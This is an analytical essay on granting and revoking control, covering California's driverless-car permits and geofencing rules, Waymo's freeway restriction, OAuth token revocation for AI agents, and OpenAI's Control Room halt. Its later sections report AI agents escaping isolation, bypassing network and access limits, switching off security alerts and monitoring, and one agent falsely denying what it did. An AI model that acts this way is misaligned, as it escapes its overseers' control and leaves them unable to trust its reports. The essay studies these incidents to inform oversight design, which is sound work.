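A company needs a deployment permit before it can run a driverless service. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a maker of ordinary-sized vehicles must first test them for at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads, in the conditions it wants the permit to cover. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk.

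The permit sits at the top of several layers of authority.

| Layer | Who grants or uses it | Scope | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment permit | The DMV grants it to the manufacturer | Approved models, road types, areas and hours | Suspension, revocation or surrender |
| Operational design domain | The manufacturer defines it in its application | Conditions in which the car may drive itself | The car leaves those conditions |
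| Remote support | The manufacturer's staff | Advice to a car, or driving it from a distance | The staff member finishes or the link fails |
| Override | Police and firefighters at the car | One car, in an emergency | They hand the car back |
| Emergency geofencing | An emergency official sends it to the manufacturer | Closes an area to the fleet | The stated time runs out |

The manufacturer has to apply again to add a new type of road or a new area, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For most vehicles, it also has to drive another 25,000 test miles. These requirements make expanding a permit slow, although the DMV can restrict one in a day.

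#### The operational design domain

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the operational design domain as the conditions (for example, time of day and type of road) in which an automated driving system is "specifically designed to function". The manufacturer must certify that its vehicles are "designed to be incapable of operating in the autonomous mode outside" that domain. It must also list conditions the vehicles can't handle reliably, such as some kinds of bad weather, and describe how the vehicles react to those conditions.

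This is an interlock, and it works well for limits that software can check against a map or a clock. A lane that a road crew closed an hour ago is much harder to recognize, because the lane is still on the map and the speed limit and weather may be within the approved range. If the sensors miss the cones or the software misinterprets them, the car can't detect that it has left its domain. The trains on the Cambrian Coast line had a similar problem, since their computers couldn't detect a speed restriction that was missing from the data.

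The rules partly address this by requiring manufacturers to keep their maps consistent with changes on the road. In their procedures, manufacturers must consider reliable public information "when appropriate", which gives them a good deal of discretion over whether to consider notices of planned roadworks.

#### Help from a distance

California distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers. A remote assistant can give a car information or a new goal, or prompt it to stop safely, but doesn't drive it. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.

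A driverless car needs a communication link to such staff, and the manufacturer must continuously monitor both the car and the link over a redundant network. The manufacturer must also describe what the car does if the link weakens or fails. The deployment rules do not limit how long a car may keep driving without contact, so this depends on each company's design.

The rules call the fallback state a minimal risk condition, defined as "a stable, stopped condition". The car should first move away from active traffic lanes where practicable. Stopping makes sense after a sensor failure on an ordinary street, but a stopped car can be a serious obstacle outside a burning building.

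#### Help at the car

Under section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751*, emergency officials dealing with an individual driverless car can call a dedicated telephone line or use a two-way voice device in the car. Either must connect them to a remote operator within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If the car has an override that can be used on the spot, police and firefighters must have access to it, and the manufacturer must train them.

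The 30 seconds cover the time to reach an operator, not the time to move the car. Suppose 40 cars have stopped in one district, each takes a remote operator three minutes to move, and five operators are free:

40 × 3 / 5 = 24 minutes

With enough staff answering phones, the company could meet the 30-second requirement for every call and still leave cars in the road for most of that time. Individual calls are suitable for a single stranded car, but for a whole district officials need an order that applies to every car at once.

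Section 38751 also sets no order of priority between a remote operator and a firefighter using the override. If the operator sends a command while the firefighter is moving the car, the car's design determines which of them controls it. The firefighter should have priority. A display in the car should also show who has control, since the sailors on the USS John S. McCain did not clearly understand who controlled their ship.

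### The two-minute duty

Within two minutes of receiving an emergency geofencing message, a manufacturer of driverless cars "shall issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area identified". This deadline applies only to the manufacturer's instruction, and the law sets no deadline for the cars to be out of the area.

In its April announcement, the DMV described the effect more strongly. It told the public that any car already inside the zone must exit and that no more may enter, and warned that violations could lead to permit restrictions or suspension, depending on the circumstances. But under the wording of the statute, a company that sends its instruction after 90 seconds meets the two-minute deadline even if one of its cars is still stuck in front of a fire station an hour later. Meeting the deadline is not a complete defence, because the DMV could still act if it found that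 the fleet posed an unreasonable risk.

Dispatchers, police officers and first responders may send these messages. The emergency must be a sudden, unexpected event that requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A planned parade would not normally qualify, but a fire during the parade would.

An official who wants to start using the system first notifies the manufacturer, which then has 30 business days (about six weeks) to supply the information needed to send messages. An agency that gave notice on 1 July, the day the law took effect, might have had to wait until mid-August. The telephone line was supposed to be available in the meantime, but agencies that expect to need exclusion zones should complete the set-up well before an emergency.

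The statute's geofencing requirement also covers driverless trucks. But commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more are exempt from the rules on voice devices and overrides, and the DMV requires a certificate of geofencing compliance only for lighter vehicles.

### From the message to the empty street

A car leaves an exclusion zone only after several people and systems have done their part:

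1. An official decides to close an area and chooses its limits and duration.
2. The official sends a message to each manufacturer with cars nearby.
3. The manufacturer turns the message into an area on its map and instructs the fleet.
4. The instruction reaches each car over a radio network.
5. Cars outside change their routes, and cars inside look for a way out.
6. The cars inside drive across the boundary.

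The two-minute limit covers only the third step. Suppose the official needs one minute for the first two steps, the manufacturer uses its full two minutes, and the instruction takes 10 seconds to reach a car that is 600 metres from the edge of the zone. At an average of 20 km/h, the car needs another 108 seconds to drive out:

60 + 120 + 10 + 108 = 298 seconds, or about 5 minutes

In traffic moving at 5 km/h, the drive alone takes 432 seconds and the total exceeds 10 minutes. Instant forwarding by the manufacturer would save two minutes in both cases. More cars can also enter while the manufacturer prepares its instruction, since a car travelling at 40 km/h covers 1.3 km in two minutes.

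#### Ambiguous messages

The statute lets officials use any commonly available means of communication and identify the location by street address, intersection, coordinates or another customary method. This helps a small fire department without special software, but a computer can't determine from "the fire at Fifth and Main" whether to close one junction or ten blocks. The manufacturer has to guess or ask, and asking uses up part of the two minutes.

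A standard digital message with a boundary and an end time would avoid this. Service suppliers for drone operators already exchange airspace closures in that form. Officials would still need a simpler backup, because someone at the scene may have only a telephone.

An open system also attracts false messages. Someone impersonating a dispatcher could clear a district of robotaxis or send many of them into surrounding streets. The deployment rules require manufacturers to meet industry standards for defending against false vehicle control commands. During the 30-day set-up, a company and an agency can agree on contacts and a way to authenticate messages, though a slow check would delay genuine orders too.

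#### Cars out of contact

A car with no radio link can't receive the instruction. Mobile networks may be congested or without power in the same emergency that made the closure necessary, and a second network helps only if it doesn't depend on the same masts and power supply.

A European train brakes if it receives no radio message for a set time. The same rule would keep driverless cars from driving far into a new exclusion zone without contact, but a network failure across a city could then stop every car in the fleet within minutes. A better rule might let cars continue for a short time along a route the company had recently checked, then park away from junctions and emergency access roads. They would need to choose the parking places while the link was still working.

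#### Cars with no way out

A car may receive the instruction but be unable to follow it, for example if fire hoses block one end of the street and a police car blocks the other. If the driving software finds no acceptable route, it will probably put the car in its fallback state and stop inside the zone. A remote assistant can suggest another route, and an official can use the override if the car has one.

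Leaving is sometimes the wrong action. An ambulance crew may need a car to stay still while they pass, or a passenger may be trying to get out. An instruction to the whole fleet can't account for these cases, so the person at the scene needs to be able to hold one car back without cancelling the zone. They can do this through the voice device and remote operator if the operator can exempt that car from the fleet-wide instruction.

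Signallers have a related problem with emergency areas for trains, but a train can usually stay where it has stopped. To comply with the order, a car in an exclusion zone may have to keep driving through streets that the emergency has just changed.

Manufacturers' quarterly reports to the DMV could help show where this chain fails. The reports must already cover miles driven and immobilised cars, but the deployment rules don't require them to list geofencing messages or how long each area took to clear. Three timestamps for each message would be enough: when the company received it, when the company instructed the fleet, and when the last car left.

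### When the exclusion zone expires

Each message must include an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. An official may extend it if necessary. When the time runs out, the company no longer has to keep its cars away, even if nobody has confirmed that the emergency is over.

According to the text changes that California DMV (2026) published in January, an earlier draft would have prohibited driverless cars from the area until the agency that sent the message authorised travel to resume. Commenters considered this inconsistent with the statute, and the department agreed, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The adopted wording instead follows the statute in using an initial duration and extensions.

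Suppose an official closes a street for one hour at 14:00 because of a fire. At 15:00 the fire is still burning, but the official is busy and doesn't send an extension until 15:05. If the company takes two minutes to pass it on to its cars, they will have been free to enter the street for seven minutes, even though no message failed and no company broke a rule.

Unlike a lease, which ends permission when it expires, an emergency exclusion zone ends a prohibition, so driverless cars regain permission to enter even if the official says nothing. A grid crew's clearance avoids this automatic return of permission because it has no expiry time.

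There is a reasonable argument for automatic expiry, since officials forget to cancel closures and a forgotten zone could keep robotaxis away from a hospital or a railway station for days. But ending a zone too early is a more serious mistake than delaying passengers, because it can put a car in the path of a fire engine.

The statute allows extensions but doesn't expressly provide for ending a zone early. If officials could end zones early, they could set a longer initial period and reopen the area once it was safe. Under the existing law, a company could warn the official ten minutes before a zone expires and ask whether to extend it. The company could also keep its cars out until it received an answer, since the law doesn't require the cars to return when the zone expires.

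### Restricting a permit, with and without notice

The DMV can restrict a permit without suspending it. It may limit fleet size, the areas and types of road the cars use, or the hours and weather in which they operate. It may also require a test driver or support worker in each car. A restriction lets the rest of the service continue, which should make the department more willing to act before the evidence would justify a full suspension.

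Restrictions, suspensions and revocations can follow either of two procedures.

| | Ordinary procedure | Immediate procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ground | Unreasonable risk, or a breach of the rules | Imminent hazard |
| Start of the order | After 30 days' written notice | At once |
| Time to request a hearing | 10 days, for a hearing before the order starts | 5 days |
| Date of the hearing | Before the order starts | Within 21 days of the request |
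| Effect while the case is undecided | The order has to wait | The order applies |

A slow hearing therefore favours the company under the ordinary procedure and the DMV under the immediate one. This is sensible if the DMV reserves immediate orders for urgent dangers. The DMV's director conducts the hearing or appoints a DMV officer or employee to do it, so a company that disputes the evidence must argue before the agency that issued the order.

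An imminent hazard exists when a severe injury is substantially likely unless operations stop or shrink before an investigation can finish. The DMV can act before anyone is hurt and before it knows exactly why the software failed. Other grounds for immediate action include misrepresenting safety information and an open federal recall of the automated driving system. An immediate suspension based on a recall can cover only the recalled vehicles.

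The section on immediate restrictions refers to a hazard from "autonomous vehicle testing", although it governs permits for commercial deployment. A separate section lets the DMV act immediately when deployment poses an imminent hazard, so this drafting slip probably doesn't weaken the department's powers.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them twice within a year because its cars drove into construction zones.

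| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 May 2026 | Waymo cars enter active construction zones on California freeways |
| Later in May | Waymo pauses freeway rides in four metropolitan areas |
| June | Waymo files a federal recall report |
| Late July | Freeway rides resume |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
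| 11 November | The DMV's freeway restriction takes effect |
| 17 November | The restriction becomes public |

#### The first pause and the recall

The May pause covered Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The software recall applied to 3,871 vehicles (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026). Waymo described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones in its recall report (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

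More than a dozen incursions suggest a general weakness rather than one badly marked closure. Waymo updated its software and made other improvements, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return of freeway rides on 29 July. The DMV had also imposed its own restriction after the May incidents. The next incursions the DMV cited came just over three months after the service resumed.

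#### Two incidents in two days

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered the closure on US 101. Human drivers make this mistake too, but one driver's error is little evidence of how other drivers will behave, while cars that run the same software can repeat an error whenever they meet the same conditions. The incident is therefore a stronger reason to restrict the fleet than the same mistake by three unrelated drivers would be to restrict human driving.

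The next day, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which police vehicles slow or hold back the traffic behind them, usually to protect something ahead. A Waymo car tried to get past them. In the video that Potter describes, an officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down.

An emergency geofencing message might have kept cars away from that stretch of freeway, but a traffic break moves along the road and may last only a few minutes. It could have been over by the time an officer had sent the message and the company had taken its allowed two minutes to act on it. So the car has to recognise the police vehicles and respond to them itself.

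#### The finding and its reach

The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered active work zones. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, linked the decision to similar incidents on 18 May and the measures that followed them.

The order changed both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, so the company can't avoid it by calling the trips tests. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, and Potter reports that it is doing so. These tests let Waymo collect evidence for lifting the order, and the specialists can brake if the software fails again.

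The DMV could have closed the freeways to driverless cars only during the hours when road crews usually work, or only in the Bay Area, but neither limit would have fitted the evidence well. Waymo can use the same software in Los Angeles, and the second incident involved a police operation that could have happened at any hour. Surface streets stayed open, although they have roadworks and police vehicles too. A car that makes the same mistake there is usually travelling more slowly, so workers have more time to get out of the way and the car can stop in a shorter distance.

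Most of the revocation time was spent deciding. Five days passed between the traffic break and the restriction, but software can route a fleet away from freeways much faster. The 30-day procedure would have delayed the order until December, so acting immediately mattered. However, the restriction became public only on 17 November, six days after it began. Road crews and police officers would have had good reason to want that information sooner.

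#### Waymo's response

Waymo extended the pause to its other markets, where California has no authority. It had offered freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company said it was reviewing its performance and working with California officials to resume freeway service. Its service on surface streets continued, at more than half a million trips a week.

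Waymo also stressed that the encounters on US 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, as reported in Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, and elsewhere. This is relevant to how much harm the cars have done, but it doesn't answer the DMV's finding about the likelihood of a severe injury, because a car can pass through several work zones without hitting anybody and still be a danger to the next crew.

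Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. That description is hard to accept, because the company's own recall report includes a dozen or more incursions. Waymo's broader safety record is a better argument. The company claims that its trips without a driver have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. Even if both figures are right, they average over all kinds of driving, and a fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall while handling one rare situation badly. The appropriate response to such a pattern is to restrict the fleet in that situation and leave the rest of the service alone, which is roughly what the DMV did.

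#### Conditions for returning

Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV will review the corrections and decide whether freeway driving can resume. It can keep the restriction if it finds remaining deficiencies or if new information points to an imminent hazard.

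This standard is stricter than some of the wording in the rules. One section requires a restricted company to stop the affected operations until the DMV has verified that the company "has described" how it addressed the problem. A description is weak evidence of a fix, particularly after a recall and software updates failed to prevent a recurrence. Another section requires the DMV to be satisfied that the company has addressed the deficiencies, and the conditions for Waymo follow that approach.

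The rules don't prescribe a test of how the cars handle road closures. A convincing test would use closures not encountered during development, with different arrangements of cones, signs and vehicles, and count every failure. It should also include closures missing from the map, to show whether the cars can detect them on their own. Driving on open freeways would add little evidence, because a car can go thousands of miles without meeting a road crew.

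If Waymo received the order on 11 November, it had until 16 November to request a hearing, and a hearing requested on that last day would have been due by 7 December. In its public statements, Waymo describes cooperating with the DMV, not challenging the order. As of 18 November, the DMV had given no timetable for its review, and it does not appear to have lifted the restriction by early December.

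### A permit with no end date

A deployment permit, which lets a manufacturer carry the public commercially, stays valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the manufacturer gives it up. Testing permits must be renewed every two years, so they are the only ones California reviews on a fixed schedule.

Passengers and cities come to rely on a commercial service, and a paperwork delay shouldn't take thousands of cars off the road. The DMV also receives regular data and can demand more after an incident. But with no renewal date, the DMV has to notice a problem, gather evidence and act, and in the meantime the company can keep operating without showing that its original safety case still holds.

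Since July 2026, a manufacturer applying for a deployment permit, or for a change to one, has had to certify that it can respond to geofencing messages. Because permits have no renewal date, a company that already had one and wants no changes doesn't have to certify this. The two-minute duty still applies to it, but if its system doesn't work, the DMV may not find out until an emergency.

A fixed term would not necessarily have prevented the November incidents. If Waymo's freeway permission had expired 90 days after service resumed on 29 July, the DMV would have reviewed it on 27 October, nine days before the cars entered the closure on US 101. The DMV could have renewed the permission because the previous three months had appeared successful. To catch the fault, it would have had to require new tests in construction zones before renewing.

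## AI agents: delegated permissions and halt orders

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by sending commands to other software. It may search files, change code or prepare payments for a company. The systems that receive these commands usually require permission, which normally has an end date, unlike a California deployment permit.

An agent's delegated permission is often an access token, a short piece of data that the agent attaches to each request. Many systems issue tokens under OAuth 2.0, a 2012 internet standard that lets people give a program limited access to their account with another service without handing over their password.

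### What a token contains

Suppose a clerk wants an agent to prepare supplier payments in the company's accounting service. The clerk logs in to the authorisation server, the computer that issues tokens, and approves the agent's request. The server then creates a token with these contents:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's authorisation server |
| Subject | The clerk, whose authority the agent will use |
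| Actor | The payment agent |
| Audience | The accounting service |
| Scope | Read invoices and create draft payments |
| Issued | 10:00 |
| Expires | 11:00 |

The server signs the token with a secret key. The accounting service has the matching public key, so it can verify that the token is genuine and that nobody has altered it.

The subject and actor fields connect the agent to the person who delegated the authority, but not every token has both. If a token names only the clerk, the accounting service's log will show the agent's payments as the clerk's own work, much as a grid relay attributes a command to a human operator even when an AI tool recommended it.

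### From issue to revocation

The clerk's token might have the following history:

1. At 10:00, the server issues the access token. It also gives the agent a refresh token, which the agent can exchange for a new access token later.
2. At 10:01, the agent requests some invoices. The accounting service checks the signature, audience, scope and expiry time, then sends the invoices.
3. At 10:10, the clerk notices that the agent is preparing payments to the wrong supplier and revokes its permission. The server marks both tokens as revoked.
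4. At 10:11, the agent submits another draft payment. The service repeats its checks, which all succeed, and creates the draft.
5. At 10:59, the agent requests a new access token, and the server refuses.
6. At 11:00, the old token expires.

The service accepts the payment at 10:11 because it checks tokens offline, using only the token and the stored public key. It doesn't consult the authorisation server's records, which contain the revocation. For this service, the token works like a lease that the grantor can decline to renew but can't end early.

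Services also commonly allow for small differences between clocks. With an allowance of one minute, the accounting service would accept the token until 11:01. The delay after the revocation is then

time left on the token + clock allowance = 50 + 1 = 51 minutes

An agent that sends a request every two seconds could make 1,530 requests in those 51 minutes. The service accepts the token for longer to avoid rejecting valid requests, whereas Gray and Cheriton's leases ended early for the holder.

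A train whose authority is revoked needs time to brake, but the accounting service could reject the next request if the revocation had reached it. The 51 minutes result from a decision about how often to check for revocations.

### What faster revocation costs

One remedy is to issue shorter-lived tokens. Another is an online check, in which the service asks the authorisation server whether a token is still valid. The service can reuse each answer for a short time to reduce traffic. The figures below assume 10,000 agents, each sending a request every two seconds, and a one-minute clock allowance for offline checks.

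| Method | Longest time a revoked token still works | Load on the authorisation server |
|---|---|---|
| Offline check, 60-minute tokens | 61 minutes | About 3 renewals a second |
| Offline check, 5-minute tokens | 6 minutes | About 33 renewals a second |
| Online check, answers reused for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | About 333 checks a second |
| Online check of every request | Almost none | 5,000 checks a second |

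A service could check tokens offline when an agent reads an invoice and online when the agent prepares a payment, since an agent that keeps reading for a few minutes after its permission is revoked usually does less harm than one that keeps spending. The authorisation server could also send the service a message to reject any of the agent's tokens issued before 10:10. This cutoff resembles a fencing number, but it works only if the message arrives.

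When the authorisation server is down, a service that relies on online checks must either refuse every agent or accept tokens that may have been revoked. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci and Lu, favours refusal whenever a system can't confirm that an action is authorised. They wrote it for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that develops identity standards.

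Refusal is the safer default for a new payment, but it can leave other jobs half done. If the checks start to fail while an agent is moving customer records between two databases, the records may be left split between them. The fallback state for such a job should include a way to finish or undo the current step.

### When one agent delegates to another

The payment agent may pass part of its task to a second agent, such as one that verifies suppliers' bank details. The crudest method is to give the second agent a copy of the payment agent's token. The second agent can then do everything the payment agent can, and its actions appear in the log as the payment agent's. Bucci and Lu warn that people may resort to this kind of sharing when a system can't issue a narrower permission.

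Token exchange, added to OAuth in 2020, is a better method. The first agent presents its token to the authorisation server and requests a new one for the second agent, perhaps with permission only to read supplier details. The new token names the clerk as the subject and the second agent as the actor, and it can list the first agent as an earlier actor. Under the standard, however, services must ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. The list can help an investigator reconstruct what happened, but a service can't use it to reject requests that passed through an untrusted agent.

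A chain of exchanges can also outlast the original approval. Suppose every new token lasts 60 minutes. The first agent's token expires at 11:00, but at 10:59 it obtains one for the second agent that lasts until 11:59. At 11:58, the second agent obtains one for a third, valid until 12:58. The clerk approved one hour of access, but the chain lasts almost three. The authorisation server can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from, so that the whole chain ends at 11:00.

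That limit doesn't help if the clerk revokes the permission at 10:10. To stop the whole chain at once, the server must have recorded which tokens came from the revoked one, and every service in the chain must check tokens online. If the bank-details service checks them offline, the second agent can keep reading from it until that agent's token expires. When the agents belong to different companies, the second company's server may have issued tokens that the first company's server has no record of. The clerk then has no single place to check which agents still have access.

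### Proposals for delegated authority

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on OAuth and a related login standard. In its design, the person and the agent have separate credentials. A third credential, the delegation token, links the two and limits what the agent may do. A service can then verify that a particular person authorised a particular agent, which an ordinary login doesn't show. The paper also proposes translating permissions written in everyday language into access rules that people can inspect.

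A signed delegation would fix the problem of the payment log that names only the clerk. It can't guarantee that the clerk's instruction is translated correctly. "Pay the usual suppliers" could become a list of everyone the company paid last month, including a supplier the clerk is now in dispute with. It also doesn't shorten the revocation delay if services continue to check the delegation offline. And when the first agent brings in a second, somebody still has to decide how much of the clerk's authority the first may pass on.

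Bucci and Lu concentrate on that last problem. They want each delegate to receive only the authority its task requires, and the conditions to stay attached as that authority moves between systems. They consider checking the permission at the moment of action more important than issuing the credential, because somebody may have revoked the permission in the meantime. They also call for records that connect each action to the person or organisation whose authority ultimately permitted it.

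The draft sets governance requirements but doesn't prescribe a technology, and its abstract is still a placeholder. It leaves some hard choices to whoever writes the detailed rules. Bucci and Lu accept that no design can prevent a revocation from arriving while an action is under way. They ask for rules on whether such an action may finish, but don't propose any. For a payment, a sensible rule would be to cancel anything the bank has not yet sent and report the rest to the clerk.

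When an agent needs more authority partway through a task, they want explicit review of any expansion, but also controls that adapt to the agent's changing needs without a person intervening at every step. These aims are in some tension, but both can be met if a person sets an outer limit in advance and software approves requests within it. The agent could then get access to another invoice folder automatically, while a request to release money would go to the clerk.

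In a February 2026 concept paper, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US standards institute NIST, proposed a project to show how companies can use existing standards, including OAuth, to identify and authorise agents. The centre asked for advice on how to keep permissions to a minimum when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need, and how to handle authority that an agent uses on somebody's behalf. South and colleagues and the DIF draft leave most of the concept paper's questions open. A practical demonstration could produce tested configurations, which would be a useful addition to those two proposals.

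### OpenAI's 35-second halt

Revoking a token stops an agent from using one service. A developer that runs the model can instead cut off the model output the agent needs to choose its next action. OpenAI has built a system called Control Room to do this across its research computers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal use, and public release. The company tightened its requirements after research models escaped their isolated environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it can't yet count on a model's training alone to prevent harm.

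OpenAI's *Control Room* sets a limit of 35 seconds between a decision to stop or pause a job and the end of the model's output. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how a monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request.

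The delay happens because that software reuses recent answers about which jobs have permission. The third row of the table above shows the same compromise, with a similar result. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

Two features make the halt more dependable. It acts where the model runs, so it doesn't depend on whether each researcher has written a stop function into their program. And if Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers until the service returns, so an agent in one of those jobs that disabled it would cut off its own output.

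#### Before the 35 seconds

The 35 seconds start only when somebody, or a monitoring program, has decided to stop the job. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system picking up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and if they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. With the halt added, the total is

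30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds = 1 hour and 35 seconds

Stopping an agent took longer in a real case on 20 September, when an agent in training got around the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it 3 minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that it took another 2.5 hours to stop the job. A 35-second halt would have saved much of that time if the reviewers already knew what had happened and were struggling to stop the job, but little if they spent most of it working out what had happened.

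OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent blocks. Its system now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For that kind of breach, revocation no longer waits for a human decision, but false alarms also stop some jobs.

#### After the output stops

Control Room stops the model from producing anything more, but it can't recall what the agent has already sent. An email stays in the recipient's inbox, and another company's server keeps processing an order it has accepted. If the agent has started an ordinary program on another computer, that program can keep running without the model. The program may also have a copy of the agent's access token, which a service that checks tokens offline will accept until the token expires.

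A complete halt therefore requires somebody to use Control Room, revoke the job's tokens, stop the programs it started and find out which of its commands other systems have already carried out. For the payment agent, the last step is to compare the drafts in the accounting service with the invoices, and to call the bank if any money has left the account.

AI agents may send a large number of commands in a short time. OpenAI has assembled as many as 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If each agent sent one command every five seconds, together they could send 70,000 in 35 seconds. In isolated research, most of these commands would stay inside the company's own test environments, which limits the harm they could do.

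#### Outside the research computers

The 35-second figure applies to research jobs. Control Room covers all research jobs that use OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to others. OpenAI's public products run on a more centralised system with its own procedures for taking a model offline, according to 凤凰网.

In the stage between these two, staff use a new model for their daily work. The model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages, its source code and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI still monitors all use of its most advanced models at this stage, but it relies more on the model's behaviour and on software that screens risky actions. A late halt could allow more damage here than in research, because the agent's commands affect systems the company depends on.

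### The October 2026 disclosures

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each described agents that had gone further than people intended. Both of OpenAI's main cases came from internal coding work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October, an agent repairing a system switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier received an instruction not to send messages while searching the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts.

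In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent was moving a program to a new setup. It removed the program's connection to the monitoring system to make the program match an example the agent was following. It then falsely told the user that it had not.

Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

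OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, in which the agents pursued their tasks too doggedly. But it said it had no satisfying explanation yet, and it had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring. The false denial is harder to explain as over-persistence, although an agent can also misreport its own work by mistake. OpenAI is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring and trying to make monitoring harder to disable. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not rank the incidents among its most severe. That may be fair given the immediate harm, but an agent that switches off alerts also makes it less likely that anybody will notice the next problem.

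*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four groups of cases, which involved systems outside the company. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and avoided limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

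Anthropic estimated that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and considered them much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. It notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names outsiders have little they can use to check the estimate.

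### Stated and enforced scope

People can limit an agent's authority by giving it instructions or by restricting which commands the receiving system accepts. If the clerk tells the payment agent to "only prepare drafts", the limit depends on the agent interpreting the instruction correctly and following it. If the agent's token covers only drafts, the accounting service rejects any attempt to release money, regardless of how the agent interpreted the instruction.

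The OpenAI agents made errors about the stated scope of their authority. In the first case, the agent treated an instruction to do less in one part of the task as a reason to disable a safeguard in another. This case casts particular doubt on more careful wording as a solution, because the instruction was a restriction, not a permission.

The agents could act on these readings because the systems they were working on accepted the changes. The attempts would have failed if the agents' permissions had excluded the monitoring settings, or if changing those settings had required a second person's approval. This protection works whether an agent is overzealous or trying to evade monitoring, so OpenAI can introduce it without first determining which is true. The drawback is that an agent that repairs test systems may sometimes have a good reason to change an alert and would have to wait for a person.

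In Anthropic's cases, a token or fee protected some of the data and the fetch tool had limits, but Claude found ways around both. An enforced limit works only if it covers every route to the protected system, and a website may offer several routes to the same data.

A public website that accepts forms from anyone can't detect that an agent was told not to submit the sensitive form, so the agent's developer has to enforce that limit before the request leaves its own systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the program flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

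Blocking an action in advance avoids having to recall it later, but the program has to recognise the attempt. Anthropic also checked records of recent tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of its isolation tools to reach off-limits outside resources. It did find that models had made use of mistakes in how people had configured those tools, though without compromising outside systems. Companies therefore need to test enforced limits by sending commands the system should reject, as DNV did with the substation relay.

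Some limits are difficult to enforce. The accounting service can restrict the payment agent to known suppliers and to drafts below a certain amount, but it can't easily determine whether the company owes the money. Bucci and Lu note that credentials often don't specify what a permission is for, so an agent can stay within its technical permissions and still do something the person didn't intend. The clerk could let the agent prepare any draft within the enforced limits but reserve the authority to release payments. This protects the company's money only if the clerk compares each draft with the invoice before approving it.

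## What the cases share, where they differ and what follows for regulation

In each of the eight cases, someone grants limited control and someone can revoke it. The table lists the main grant in each case. The revocation times are only roughly comparable, because some are measured from the first warning and others from the order to stop.

| Case | Grantor | Holder | Scope | Expiry | Means of revocation | Revocation time | Fallback state | What enforces exclusive control |
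|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
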